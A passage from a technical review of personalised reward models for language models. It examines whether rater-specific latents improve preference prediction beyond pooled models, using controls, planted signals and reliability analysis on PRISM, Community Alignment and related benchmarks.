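Swapping latents between people who ask about different things can also exaggerate the result, as it did for the invented physicians and lay people, whose preferences were identical. A stricter version swaps latents only between raters with similar prompts, such as two physicians, and keeps each rater's own feature weights and position habit. A difference between the rater's own latent and the borrowed one then can't come from their topics or their weights on the listed properties.

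Shuffling identities goes further because it requires retraining the model. The researcher randomly reassigns the training pairs to raters, keeping the number of pairs per rater the same, and fits new latents to these artificial raters. Any gain must then be due to the fitting procedure or to chance. Repeating this 199 times shows what gains to expect when the latents carry no personal information. To be significant at the 5% level, the real gain has to exceed at least 190 of the shuffled ones. Chen and colleagues similarly reassigned participants' stated priorities to other participants 1,000 times to test whether the correct match predicted ratings better than random matches.

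When raters write their own prompts, shuffling all pairs among raters removes each person's link to topics as well as to preferences. A latent that records only topics could then outperform every shuffled version. Swapping pairs only within a topic avoids this, because each artificial rater keeps the real rater's mix of topics, such as medicine and cooking.

A related control randomises the labels. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each pair's label with a probability of one half and retrained their model. It predicted 50.6% of held-out choices in PRISM and 49.8% in Community Alignment, which is chance level. Accuracy above chance would have meant that the answer was leaking into the data.

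Randomising the labels has to come before any processing of the text. If someone had randomised them before running LoRe's faulty preprocessing code, the code would have put brackets around whichever response was now labelled as rejected. Accuracy would have stayed near 98% on meaningless labels, which would have made the fault obvious. Randomising the labels after the code had run would have hidden the fault.

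The simplest check uses only held-out pairs in which the two responses barely differ on the listed properties. When Δf is zero, w_u · Δf is also zero, so any advantage the latent has on those pairs must come from something else. But few pairs qualify. If 1,000 of the 9,000 remain, the standard error of the gain is 0.77 points even before adjusting for clustering.

### Planted signals

When a latent adds nothing, either the raters don't differ in ways that matter or the method couldn't find the differences. To help tell these apart, the researcher can insert a known individual preference into the data and check whether the method recovers it.

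Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated raters, each of whom liked some of ten qualities of a response and disliked others, and had all 60 judge the same 1,200 responses. If each rater had instead judged responses tailored to that rater, a pooled model could have predicted every choice by recognising the tailored responses, without any personalisation. The simulated raters disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one test, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of the choices, while directions fitted to individual raters predicted 91%. In the other-rater test, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by an average of 40 points over four runs.

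They then planted a signal in PRISM itself. They chose one direction in embedding space, removed the participants' existing preferences along it, split them into two groups, and gave the groups opposite preferences along that direction. The planted difference was half the size of the typical difference between a chosen and a rejected response.

| Held-out pairwise accuracy (%), from Eldagla and colleagues, random direction | No signal | Planted signal |
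|---|---|---|
| One direction for everyone | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Each participant's own direction | 54.2 | 87.7 |

These results were based on 15 pairs per participant, so the method can find a strong signal even with that little data. Without a planted signal, the participants' own directions did worse than the common direction, which shows that fitting people separately can worsen performance when there is little signal to find.

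The test is less informative about weak signals. The only strengths reported are zero, this one and another eight times as large. The signal was also easy to learn in one respect, because every participant's preference lay along the same direction and differed only in sign. Real differences could be weaker and lie along many directions. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their controls don't rule out such preferences.

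A more informative design is to plant signals of decreasing strength until the method no longer detects them. If the method detects a preference that improves accuracy by two points but misses one that improves it by half a point, a null result on the real data rules out a preference of the larger size but not the smaller. In a related test, Chen and colleagues simulated ratings using PRISM's actual conversations and participants. They set the spread of feature weights between people to zero, to the value they had estimated from the real data, or to twice that value.

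It would make sense to test the sequence of nested models by planting two kinds of preference in the data. Adding the latent should improve predictions when the planted preference is one that no listed property describes. When the preference is purely about length, adding the feature weights should improve predictions, and adding the latent afterwards should not. If the latent still helps in the length case, the feature weights are not fully controlling for length, and a similar gain on real data would be weak evidence that the latent captures anything beyond the listed properties.

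### Over-control

Controlling for observable properties can also remove the effect of the values a researcher is looking for. If a rater marks down refusals on principle, and that principle affects no other choices in the data, a rater-specific weight on refusal language captures its whole effect. The latent then adds nothing, and the researcher cannot tell from the results that a value was involved.

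Here the value affects the choice through refusal language, so controlling for that language mistakenly discards evidence of the value. In the example of the physicians and lay people, by contrast, controlling for topic corrects an error. Statistical analysis of the ratings can't distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to justify each control from knowledge of how the data arose.

The same problem affects the public rankings, with quality in place of values. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is more complete, and style control removes both advantages. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether their adjusted rankings agreed better with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that doesn't depend on people's votes. Across 38 language models, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after they controlled for formatting, and 0.64 after they also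 controlled for length and language. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. But if the controls had mainly removed bias, the correlation should have risen.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The equivalent for rater latents is to fit the latent with and without the feature weights. In the invented example, suppose a model with the latent but no feature weights reaches 67.7%.

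| Held-out pairwise accuracy (invented figures) | Without latent | With latent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feature weights | 67.0% | 67.7% | 0.7 points |
| With feature weights | 67.6% | 67.9% | 0.3 points |

The latent's gain falls from 0.7 points to 0.3 when the feature weights are present, so 0.4 points of it overlap with the listed properties. That overlap could be pure style or could include values that people express through those properties. Reporting only the 0.7-point gain could lead readers to credit the latent with too much, while reporting only the 0.3-point gain could hide a value.

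It helps to add the controls in groups, starting with those least likely to express a value. Position on the screen and formatting could come first, then length, then refusal language, and finally properties of content such as mentions of faith. If the latent's gain disappears as soon as formatting is added, the latent was probably recording style. If the gain lasts until refusal language is added, readers can see where the ambiguity arises, but it remains unclear whether the latent reflects principle or irritation. The researcher should fix the groups and their order before looking at the results, because some orders will make the latent look better than others.

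### Counterfactual rewriting

A rater who marks down refusals might object to their stock phrases or to the refusal itself. The two rarely appear apart in existing responses, but a language model can rewrite a refusal to remove the stock phrases while still declining the request. Comparing the personalised reward before and after the rewrite shows whether the reward model penalises the stock phrases or the refusal itself for this rater.

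*RATE* (2024) uses rewrites of this kind to measure how a property affects a reward model's scores. The language model may also smooth the prose or drop a detail, so the method rewrites each response twice, first to change the property and then to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original response, because both have been rewritten by the language model.

Suppose a religious reply to a grieving person scores 1.0 with a religious rater's latent. A secular rewrite scores 0.2, and rewriting that version to restore the religious language raises the score to 0.7. Comparing the original with the secular rewrite puts the effect of religious language at 0.8. But the original also scores 0.3 higher than the second rewrite, which is religious too, so that 0.3 comes from other changes made in rewriting. Comparing the two rewrites gives a better estimate of 0.7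 − 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation with another rater's latent shows whether the effect is specific to the rater.

Researchers have used rewrites in training too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method in which a language model rewrites answers to change one attribute, for instance by making it worse, while changing the others as little as possible. The aim is to train a reward model to respond to the attributes that matter and ignore the rest. According to the paper, these rewrites only approximate the ideal.

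This approach is harder to apply to personal values. Researchers can safely assume that almost everyone prefers an accurate answer to the same answer with errors added, so they can label that pair themselves. But if a rewrite removes religious language, some raters will like it more and others less, so only the rater can supply the label. The same limit applies when rewrites are used as a test. They show which responses the reward model scores highly given a rater's latent, but the model may be wrong about what that rater would choose.

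## Do rater-specific terms improve prediction?

The fairest test of a rater latent compares two reward models that are identical except that only one of them contains it. Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to allow this comparison. In LoRe, a single list of weights represents both what a rater has in common with everyone else and what sets that rater apart. Reward Basis Decomposition divides the list in two:

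r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

As in LoRe, e(x, y) is the embedding of a prompt and response, and V turns it into basis rewards. All raters share the weights w̄, and the rater latent δ_u is rater u's deviation from them. Setting every δ_u to zero gives a pooled model, which scores responses along a single direction in embedding space, V w̄. The contribution of the rater-specific terms is the difference in accuracy between the full model and the pooled model.

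The embeddings come from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an existing reward model that Eldagla and colleagues didn't train any further. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, allows negative weights, unlike LoRe. This made a large difference in their simulated population, where raters had opposite tastes. With one basis reward, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89.0% of choices and LoRe predicted 50.9%. LoRe needed a second basis reward to reach 88.8%.

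Training adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · (average of ‖V δ_u‖² across raters)

The second penalty keeps each rater's direction close to the shared one unless that rater's labels provide strong evidence for moving it. Eldagla and colleagues tried values of λ_δ between 0.001 and 10 on separate validation pairs and selected 10, which allows the least personal variation. Neighbouring values gave almost the same accuracy, so this choice alone is only weak evidence that personal terms don't help.

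### Results on Community Alignment and PRISM

Eldagla and colleagues used 200 raters from Community Alignment who had judged English text and supplied at least 50 pairs each, with a median of 225. They also used 1,029 participants from PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data per person.

On Community Alignment, Skywork without further training predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67.0%. When Eldagla and colleagues set every δ_u to zero, accuracy fell by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across training runs and numbers of basis rewards. The gain over Skywork therefore came from what the raters had in common.

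The penalty on δ_u might have suppressed real differences between raters, so the comparison was repeated with nine values of λ_δ from 0 to 16. The personal terms made no clear difference at any of them. With no penalty, the change was −0.12 points with a standard deviation of 0.24. Some raters might also have supplied too few pairs to show a difference, but the result was the same for the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

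These standard deviations measure variation between training runs. They don't include the sampling error from the choice of the 9,010 test pairs. A test set of that size would probably be enough to detect a gain of a full point, but it could miss a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested raters who were new to the model, the case where LoRe had reported its largest gain. They fitted V and w̄ to 140 raters, froze both, and then learned only δ_u for each of the other 60.

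| Pairs from each new rater | Shared direction only (%) | With personal terms (%) | Difference in points (± variation between runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Learning a new rater's weights never raised accuracy above that of the shared direction. With five or ten pairs, δ_u seems to have fitted noise. With more pairs, the loss became smaller. Skywork scored 63.8% on the same 60 people, 2.9 points below the shared direction. These raters had contributed nothing to the shared direction, but it improved accuracy for them almost as much as for raters in the training data.

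In another check that supports the same conclusion, Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. Accuracy hardly depended on whose labels the model had learned from. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's held-out choices, and the other half's own direction predicted 67.2%.

The dataset used to fit the shared direction did matter. A direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below Skywork's 63.6%, while one fitted to Community Alignment predicted 70.5%. "Shared" here therefore means common to a group of people judging a particular collection of responses. The size of the shared gain is also uncertain, because the 70.5% comes from a separate fit in which the gain over Skywork was 6.9 points instead of 3.0.

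The evidence on PRISM is more limited. On a single split of the data, the shared direction reached 63.3% and Skywork 59.0%. In the other-rater test, a participant's own direction did about as well as another participant's, both in PRISM and in Community Alignment. Chen and colleagues, using a different kind of model, also found a negligible gain from personal information in PRISM.

### Limits of the positive controls

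Eldagla and colleagues' tests with planted preferences show that their method can detect strong individual differences. A simulated rater's own direction outperformed another rater's by 40 points, and planting a signal in PRISM raised the fitted model's accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method also identified which of the two planted groups a participant belonged to 99% of the time, compared with 56% without a planted signal. The results were similar whether the planted preference was for a random direction, confident text or fluent text.

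Both controls put the preference directly into Skywork's embeddings, in the linear form that the method assumes, so they can't show whether the embeddings contain the things that real people disagree about. Skywork was trained to give a single score for everyone, so its embeddings may have lost details that matter only to some raters. A preference might also be non-linear, like the preference for an ideal length that PAL can represent.

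Even when Eldagla and colleagues simulated raters with planted preferences, about half of the raters' fitted directions lay closer to another rater's planted direction than to their own. Inexact directions can still predict choices well, because raters with similar tastes make many of the same choices. But the method could miss finer differences between people.

### PRISM-X, an experiment with returning participants

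P-DPO doesn't depend on frozen embeddings, because it trains the language model together with each rater's tokens. Kirk and colleagues tested it on people whose preferences it had learned. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta
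- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences
- the same model after P-DPO, using the participant's own ten learned tokens
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt, which for some people was the larger 70B version of Llama

Each participant held conversations in four areas: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing. The original study covered all but the last. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw one response from each model, and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100.

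| | Unmodified | Pooled | Own tokens | Described in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Rating relative to the unmodified model | – | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, but about three quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on everyone's preferences. The model with the participant's own tokens was rated 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on the 100-point scale, and its share of first choices was 3.3 percentage points higher. When participants chose one of these two models, they chose the one with their own tokens 52.7% of the time.

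Even this small advantage is doubtful. For first choices, the p-value was 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons. For the rankings after the conversation, it was 0.31. The difference in ratings was statistically significant after correction (p = 0.035), but it depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points.

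Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these errors in their main analysis and also published versions that exclude the affected data. Their coefficients imply that the 1.5-point gap shrinks to 0.7 without the trials that contained an error, and to 0.4 without any participant who encountered one. In first choices, the odds of choosing the model with personal tokens were about 12% higher than for the pooled model, both in the main analysis and after either exclusion.

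### The length adjustment

Kirk and colleagues also found that each additional 100 characters in a first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the participant's favourite. First responses averaged 306 characters for the unmodified model and 355 for the two models trained on PRISM, so the researchers repeated their analysis controlling for response length. The model with personal tokens kept a significant advantage over the unmodified model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The researchers take this as a sign that individual personalisation offers something beyond longer text.

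That conclusion requires comparing the personalised model with the pooled one, but the length-adjusted results in the paper's main text compare each with the unmodified model. A rough calculation shows why the two comparisons can differ. If every 100 extra characters multiply the odds by 1.57, 49 extra characters multiply them by about 1.25. Before the adjustment, the odds relative to the unmodified model were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the model with personal tokens. Dividing both by 1.25 leaves about 1.05 and 1.17. The pooled model's advantage over the unmodified model nearly disappears and the personalised model keeps some of its advantage, but the ratio between the two is still about 1.1.

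If the two models' responses really were equally long on average, length doesn't explain the difference between the models, but adjusting for length doesn't make that difference any more certain either. Even with equal averages, the personal tokens might produce longer answers for people who prefer long answers and shorter ones for people who don't. Only fitting a separate length weight for each participant could detect this.

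The experiment also had no equivalent of the other-rater test, because no participant talked to a model with someone else's tokens. P-DPO adds parameters and computes its loss differently from ordinary DPO, and either change could make a model slightly better for everyone. When participants said which first response felt most personalised to them, their answers didn't clearly separate the two models (p = 0.22).

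PRISM-X also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4o as a simulated judge, because P-DPO's advantage was much smaller among real people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play each participant and rank that participant's conversations. GPT-4o ranked the pooled model slightly above the personalised one. It identified the participant's favourite conversation in 40% of trials, whereas the conversation that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 69%.

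### Pooled and personalised reward models on the same benchmark

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues compared several personalised reward models on real people's choices. They selected data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena that should favour personalisation. They kept only people with at least five preference pairs, prompts that a language model judged suitable for personalised answers, and pairs where five AI judges disagreed about which response was better. The resulting benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, covers 131 people from Chatbot Arena and about 720 from PRISM.

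The paper's own method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to explain a person's past choices, then to write a short description, or persona, from the explanations that help predict the person's other choices. A reward model can then take the persona as part of its input. The comparison also includes Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which predicts new choices from examples of earlier ones.

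| Held-out pairwise accuracy (%), Llama 3.1 8B | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| The same with personas | 63.1 | 67.3 |
| The same with personas and example choices | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 54.9 |
| GPO | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| PAL | 54.2 | 56.7 |

VPL was 6 points less accurate than the pooled model on PRISM and 13 points less accurate on Chatbot Arena. The 95% margins of error were under 2 points for PRISM and between 5 and 6 points for Chatbot Arena, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, VPL was also less accurate than the pooled model on both datasets.

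However, the pooled model had more training data. VPL, PAL and GPO need several pairs from each person as context, so Ryan and colleagues trained them on the filtered data, which included 280 people for training in PRISM and only 23 in Chatbot Arena. The pooled model doesn't need this context, so they trained it on the unfiltered data, with 43,532 training examples for PRISM and 23,025 for Chatbot Arena. It might have done much worse if restricted to the same few people. The results therefore show that VPL predicted less well than a model trained on all the available data, but not that VPL's latent made its predictions worse.

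Comparing the pooled reward model with and without personas is fairer because the training pairs stay the same. Across three model sizes and two datasets, the better of the two persona versions beat the plain pooled model in three of six cases, each time by less than the margin of error. On PRISM with the 8B model, both persona versions did slightly worse.

Pooled models have also done well on PRISM in other studies. *PEBS* (2026) describes one based on Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba language model, that correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 participants who had not contributed to its training. That was about 3 points better than a pooled model based on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Using a larger language model improved accuracy more than personas did in Ryan and colleagues' tests. A personalised method that raises PRISM accuracy to 63% or 64% from a weaker starting point may therefore have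 learned only what a good pooled model would learn.

### Larger gains from written personas

Among these studies, the largest gain over a trained pooled model comes from a reward model that represents the rater in words. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a person's earlier choices, write a persona and weighted scoring criteria for the current prompt, and then score each response. They also used PersonalRewardBench, but trained their own pooled model for comparison.

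| Held-out pairwise accuracy (%) | Pooled | P-GenRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 8B models | 63.3 | 65.3 | 2.0 |
| PRISM, 70B models | 63.4 | 66.2 | 2.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 8B models | 67.2 | 72.7 | 5.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B models | 71.1 | 73.4 | 2.3 |

The 8B version's accuracy rose further, to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena, when the researchers averaged 16 scores based on the person's own history with eight based on similar people's histories.

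The choice of data may partly explain why this result differs from Eldagla and colleagues'. PersonalRewardBench contains prompts and pairs selected because people's tastes are likely to matter, whereas most pairs in the full datasets may have a response that nearly everyone prefers. A 2-point gain on the selected pairs could therefore be compatible with a much smaller gain on the full datasets.

A bigger concern is that the baseline, the pooled model, outputs a score directly, while P-GenRM writes out its reasoning first and is trained in three stages. The first stage uses examples written by OpenAI's o3 model, the second uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions, and the third adds increasingly difficult pairs. After the first stage, P-GenRM correctly predicted 57.1% of choices on PRISM, well below the pooled model. Reinforcement learning raised this to 63.8%, and the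 difficult pairs raised it to 65.3%.

These later stages can teach a model what PRISM participants generally choose, as well as how to use a particular person's history. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of removing each stage, but their main tests don't include a model with the same training and no personal history, so we can't tell how much of the 2.0-point gain comes from personalisation. Averaging many scores also makes this hard to tell, because it reduces random variation in a model's judgments whether or not they are personal.

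One P-GenRM result does resemble an other-rater test. When the model scored responses using only the histories of eight similar people, its accuracy fell to 57.7% on PRISM and 66.9% on Chatbot Arena. With the person's own history, accuracy was 7.7 points higher on PRISM and 5.8 points higher on Chatbot Arena. This is evidence that the model uses the history and that it matters whose history it is. But the model was also less accurate with borrowed histories than the pooled model was, so most of the 7.7-point difference on PRISM reflects harm from the wrong history. The history also consists of earlier turns, which can come from the same conversation, so replacing it may remove information about what the person is asking for as well as what they like.

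A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of personal information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave o3 different descriptions of PRISM participants and asked it to predict their choices on a sample of the data. Without any description, o3 was right 62.4% of the time. Demographic details raised this to 63.3%, a persona inferred from earlier choices to 64.0%, and the participant's own written instructions for an AI model to 64.2%. Combining the persona, the instructions and the participant's stated priorities gave 66.2%.

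The judge is the same in every case, so differences in training can't explain these gains of 1 to 4 points. But unlike the pooled model, o3 was not trained on PRISM choices, and a description of one participant can also convey what most participants want. The paper's example of written instructions asks for an AI that is kind, respectful and truthful, which would suit almost anyone. Giving o3 another participant's description would show how much of the gain is personal. Neither the o3 experiment nor the comparison with the pooled model controls for individual preferences about length and formatting, so even a confirmed gain wouldn't establish the third claim, that personal information helps beyond observable properties.

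### Gains from a better starting point

Other methods keep numerical latents but change how they learn them. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each rater weights on shared basis rewards, as LoRe does. Every rater's weights begin at the same learned starting point, w₀, and move a few steps to fit that rater's pairs:

w_u ← w_u − α ∇L_u(w_u)

Here L_u is the Bradley-Terry loss on the rater's pairs, ∇L_u is its gradient, and α sets the size of each step. Training chooses w₀ and the basis rewards so that, after these steps, the weights predict the same rater's choices on other pairs. It gives extra importance to raters whose choices are hard to predict. Cai and colleagues report that this method consistently outperforms the ones they compared it with.

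Because w₀ is the same for everyone, it works much like w̄ in Reward Basis Decomposition. A better starting point would improve predictions for new raters even if the personal steps that follow contributed nothing. Scoring each rater's held-out pairs with w₀ alone and again after adaptation would separate the two effects. Outperforming LoRe does not show that the personal steps help, since Eldagla and colleagues also outperformed it on Community Alignment, by 6.2 points, with personal terms that made no measurable difference.

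### Benchmarks that build in personal differences

Some benchmarks leave much more room for personalisation because of how their creators produced the labels. On the benchmark from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models score 70% to 75% without any information about the user, while a model given each user's correct scoring criteria scores 98% to 99%. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes this gap of over 20 points to personal preferences.

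Those criteria come from needs that users stated, and the correct answers follow from the criteria. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model applies a description of what someone wants. But people who choose between responses are less consistent than written criteria, and a model has to estimate each rater's latent from a limited number of those choices. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't show how much a rater latent could improve predictions of what real people choose.

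## Are people's differences stable enough to learn?

In most tests on real people, reward models with a rater latent have predicted preferences little or no better than a good pooled model. People may still differ in what they like, but those differences help prediction only if they are large enough to change which response a person prefers and consistent enough to estimate from that person's labels.

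Suppose one rater picks the longer of two responses 70% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time. The best prediction for both is the longer response, so a model given each rater's exact rate will be right no more often than a pooled model. The difference is also hard to detect. If each rater labels 20 pairs, close to the 19 comparisons a typical PRISM participant made, the second rater will pick the longer response more often than the first about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten.

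Psychologists have the same difficulty with effects that almost everyone shows. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". As *Reliability and statistical power* explains, a small group is enough to demonstrate this effect, but individuals' scores often agree poorly when researchers measure them twice. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) examined why such robust tasks are poor at telling individuals apart. When nearly everyone shows an effect to a similar degree, the true differences between people are small and measurement error can obscure them.

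The usual measure of this is reliability, the share of the variation in people's estimated scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + e²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true scores across people, and e is the standard error of one person's estimate. A model should shrink a rater's estimated feature weight towards the average by the same fraction.

### Variation between people in PRISM

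Chen and colleagues measured how much PRISM participants differ and how well their individual weights can be recovered. They used 7,978 conversations by 1,396 people, with a median of six conversations per person and an average of 3.7 rated responses in each. For each of their twelve features of a response, they fitted a model of the form

rating = α + (β + p + q) · x + other terms + error,

where x is the feature and α is the general level of ratings in the conversation. The weight on the feature has three parts. β is the average across everyone, p is a person's lasting departure from that average, and q is a further departure that applies only to one conversation. The other terms cover the remaining features, the language model that wrote the response and its position on the screen.

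A model like this estimates how widely p varies across all 1,396 people by checking whether one person's conversations resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. It doesn't need a good estimate of any one person's p to do this.

For length, the average weight was 0.23 and p had a standard deviation of 0.17. The units are standard deviations of a person's own ratings, so a response one standard deviation longer than the others typically scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. If the personal weights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people have weights between 0.06 and 0.40, and only about 9% prefer shorter responses. So most people differ in how much they like length, as the two raters in the example do, not in whether they like it.

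After correction for multiple tests, the variation between people was statistically significant for five of the twelve features: length, refusal language, lists and headings, coherence (the absence of truncated or repetitive text) and informational density (the frequency of numbers and capitalised words).

Chen and colleagues checked the result for length by simulating 100 datasets in which people had no lasting differences in that weight. The test statistic never exceeded 5.7, compared with 103 in the real data. Even when some simulated people rated more erratically than others, the statistic never exceeded 7.8.

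The researchers added these models after writing their analysis plan, so they describe the results as exploratory. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave a much less precise estimate. Its range for the variance of the length weight, −10 to 20 squared rating points, includes zero. Its central estimate implies a standard deviation of 2.4 rating points between people, compared with 4.4 in the main model. The differences may therefore be real but smaller than the main model suggests.

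### Weights estimated from half of the conversations

To test whether they could recover individual weights, Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into halves of about three conversations each. They estimated the person's weights separately in each half, then correlated the two estimates across people. If the estimates were reliable, someone with an unusually high weight on length in one half would also have a high one in the other.

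The correlation averaged 0.021 across the twelve features and was 0.018 for length. Taken alone, this could suggest that people have no lasting differences, so the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated ratings. They kept PRISM's actual participants and conversations and set the differences between people to the size they had estimated.

| Feature | SD between people | SD between one person's conversations | Correlation of halves, real | Correlation of halves, simulated |
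|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| Refusal language | 0.121 | 0.131 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Coherence | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Informational density | 0.085 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Lists and headings | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.002 | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

Real differences of the estimated size would thus produce correlations close to zero, because three conversations contain so little information about one person's weights. Doubling the differences raised the simulated correlation for length to only 0.133. With no differences, the simulated correlations stayed within 0.004 of zero.

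The split-half test can't confirm that people differ. With about 1,400 people, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the observed 0.018 for length is consistent with both the simulated 0.044 and a true value of zero. The evidence that people differ comes from the variance model.

The low correlations don't mean that participants answered at random. After each conversation, they rated how much each of seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings correlated between halves at 0.55 to 0.76. Some of that agreement comes from people who rate everything high or low, but the correlations were still 0.29 to 0.54 for how each person rated an attribute relative to the others. People report these reasons directly, whereas feature weights have to be inferred from differences between a handful of responses.

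### Predicting held-out conversations

Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helped predict how people would rank the responses in a held-out conversation. They used data from 1,307 people with at least four conversations each. They started with a pooled linear model, which ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and added one source of information at a time.

| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
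|---|---|---|
| Personal feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Personal taste for particular language models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Concrete feedback, such as written requests for shorter answers | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Gradient boosting, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct pair in about 770. Concrete feedback is the only source of personal information whose interval lies entirely above zero, and the researchers didn't correct the intervals for the twelve comparisons. The better pooled model gained more than eight times as much. About a third of its gain came from training on pairs instead of individual ratings, and the rest came from letting the model fit more complicated patterns.

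More history made no clear difference within the range that PRISM covers. The gain in predicting later conversations from earlier ones alone didn't rise steadily with the number of earlier conversations. For people with five or more earlier conversations, personal taste for language models added 0.32 points, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.79.

Personal feature weights reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings by 2.1 squared points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.7), but they didn't improve the ranking. Suppose a pooled model predicts that someone will rate the longer of two responses 6 points higher, the person's own weights predict 10, and the true gap is 12. The personal prediction is closer, but both models put the responses in the same order. When most people's weights on a feature have the same sign, much of what a latent can learn will change the size of the predicted gap without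 changing the order.

Pairwise accuracy can therefore miss useful information about the size of a person's weight on length. A developer who trains an assistant on a personalised reward needs the size as well as the sign to know how much the person values length relative to other qualities. But the improvement was small compared with the squared errors, which are probably in the hundreds because ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points.

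### How many conversations would be enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, predicts how reliability changes with the amount of data. If a given amount has reliability r, then k times as much has reliability

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Solving for k gives the amount of data needed to reach a target R:

k = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R)).

The simulated correlation of 0.044 for length is the reliability of an estimate from half of a person's data, or about three conversations. All six would give 2 × 0.044 / 1.044 = 0.08. A common target is 0.7, which requires

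k = (0.7 × 0.956) / (0.044 × 0.3) ≈ 51.

That is about 150 conversations per person. The same calculation gives about 280 for refusal language. If people differed twice as much in their weight on length, so that the correlation between halves was 0.133, about 45 conversations would be enough.

The formula assumes that the extra conversations resemble the existing ones, with similar prompts and similar variation in length. It also assumes that errors are independent across conversations and that the person's true weight stays constant however long data collection takes. The starting figure of 0.044 depends on whether the variance model correctly estimates how much people differ. If we started instead from the observed correlation for length, 0.018, the formula would give about 380 conversations.

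The answer also depends on the method of estimation. If all the responses in someone's half of the data happen to be about equally long, the estimated weight on length is very poor, and a simple correlation may still count it as heavily as anyone else's. A more efficient method would give such cases less influence. The fitted variances allow a rough calculation of what it could achieve. The weight on length has a variance of 0.17² ≈ 0.029 between people and the same again between one person's conversations. With ratings and lengths both scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, and 3.7 responses per conversation, random error adds about 1/3.7 = 0.27. The number of conversations needed for a reliability of 0.7 is then

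(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.029 + 0.27) / 0.029 ≈ 24.

This is optimistic, because it assumes that lengths vary equally in every conversation. PRISM's six conversations are too few by either calculation. If Community Alignment's raters and responses were like PRISM's, its median of 26 conversations would be about enough by the second calculation, but would give a reliability of only 0.29 by the first. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal terms in Community Alignment. That result is therefore more informative than a similar one from PRISM, but still not decisive.

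Better-designed comparisons could also reduce the requirement. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of tasks like the Stroop that gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials. The equivalent would be pairs of AI responses that differ more sharply in whatever the researcher wants to measure.

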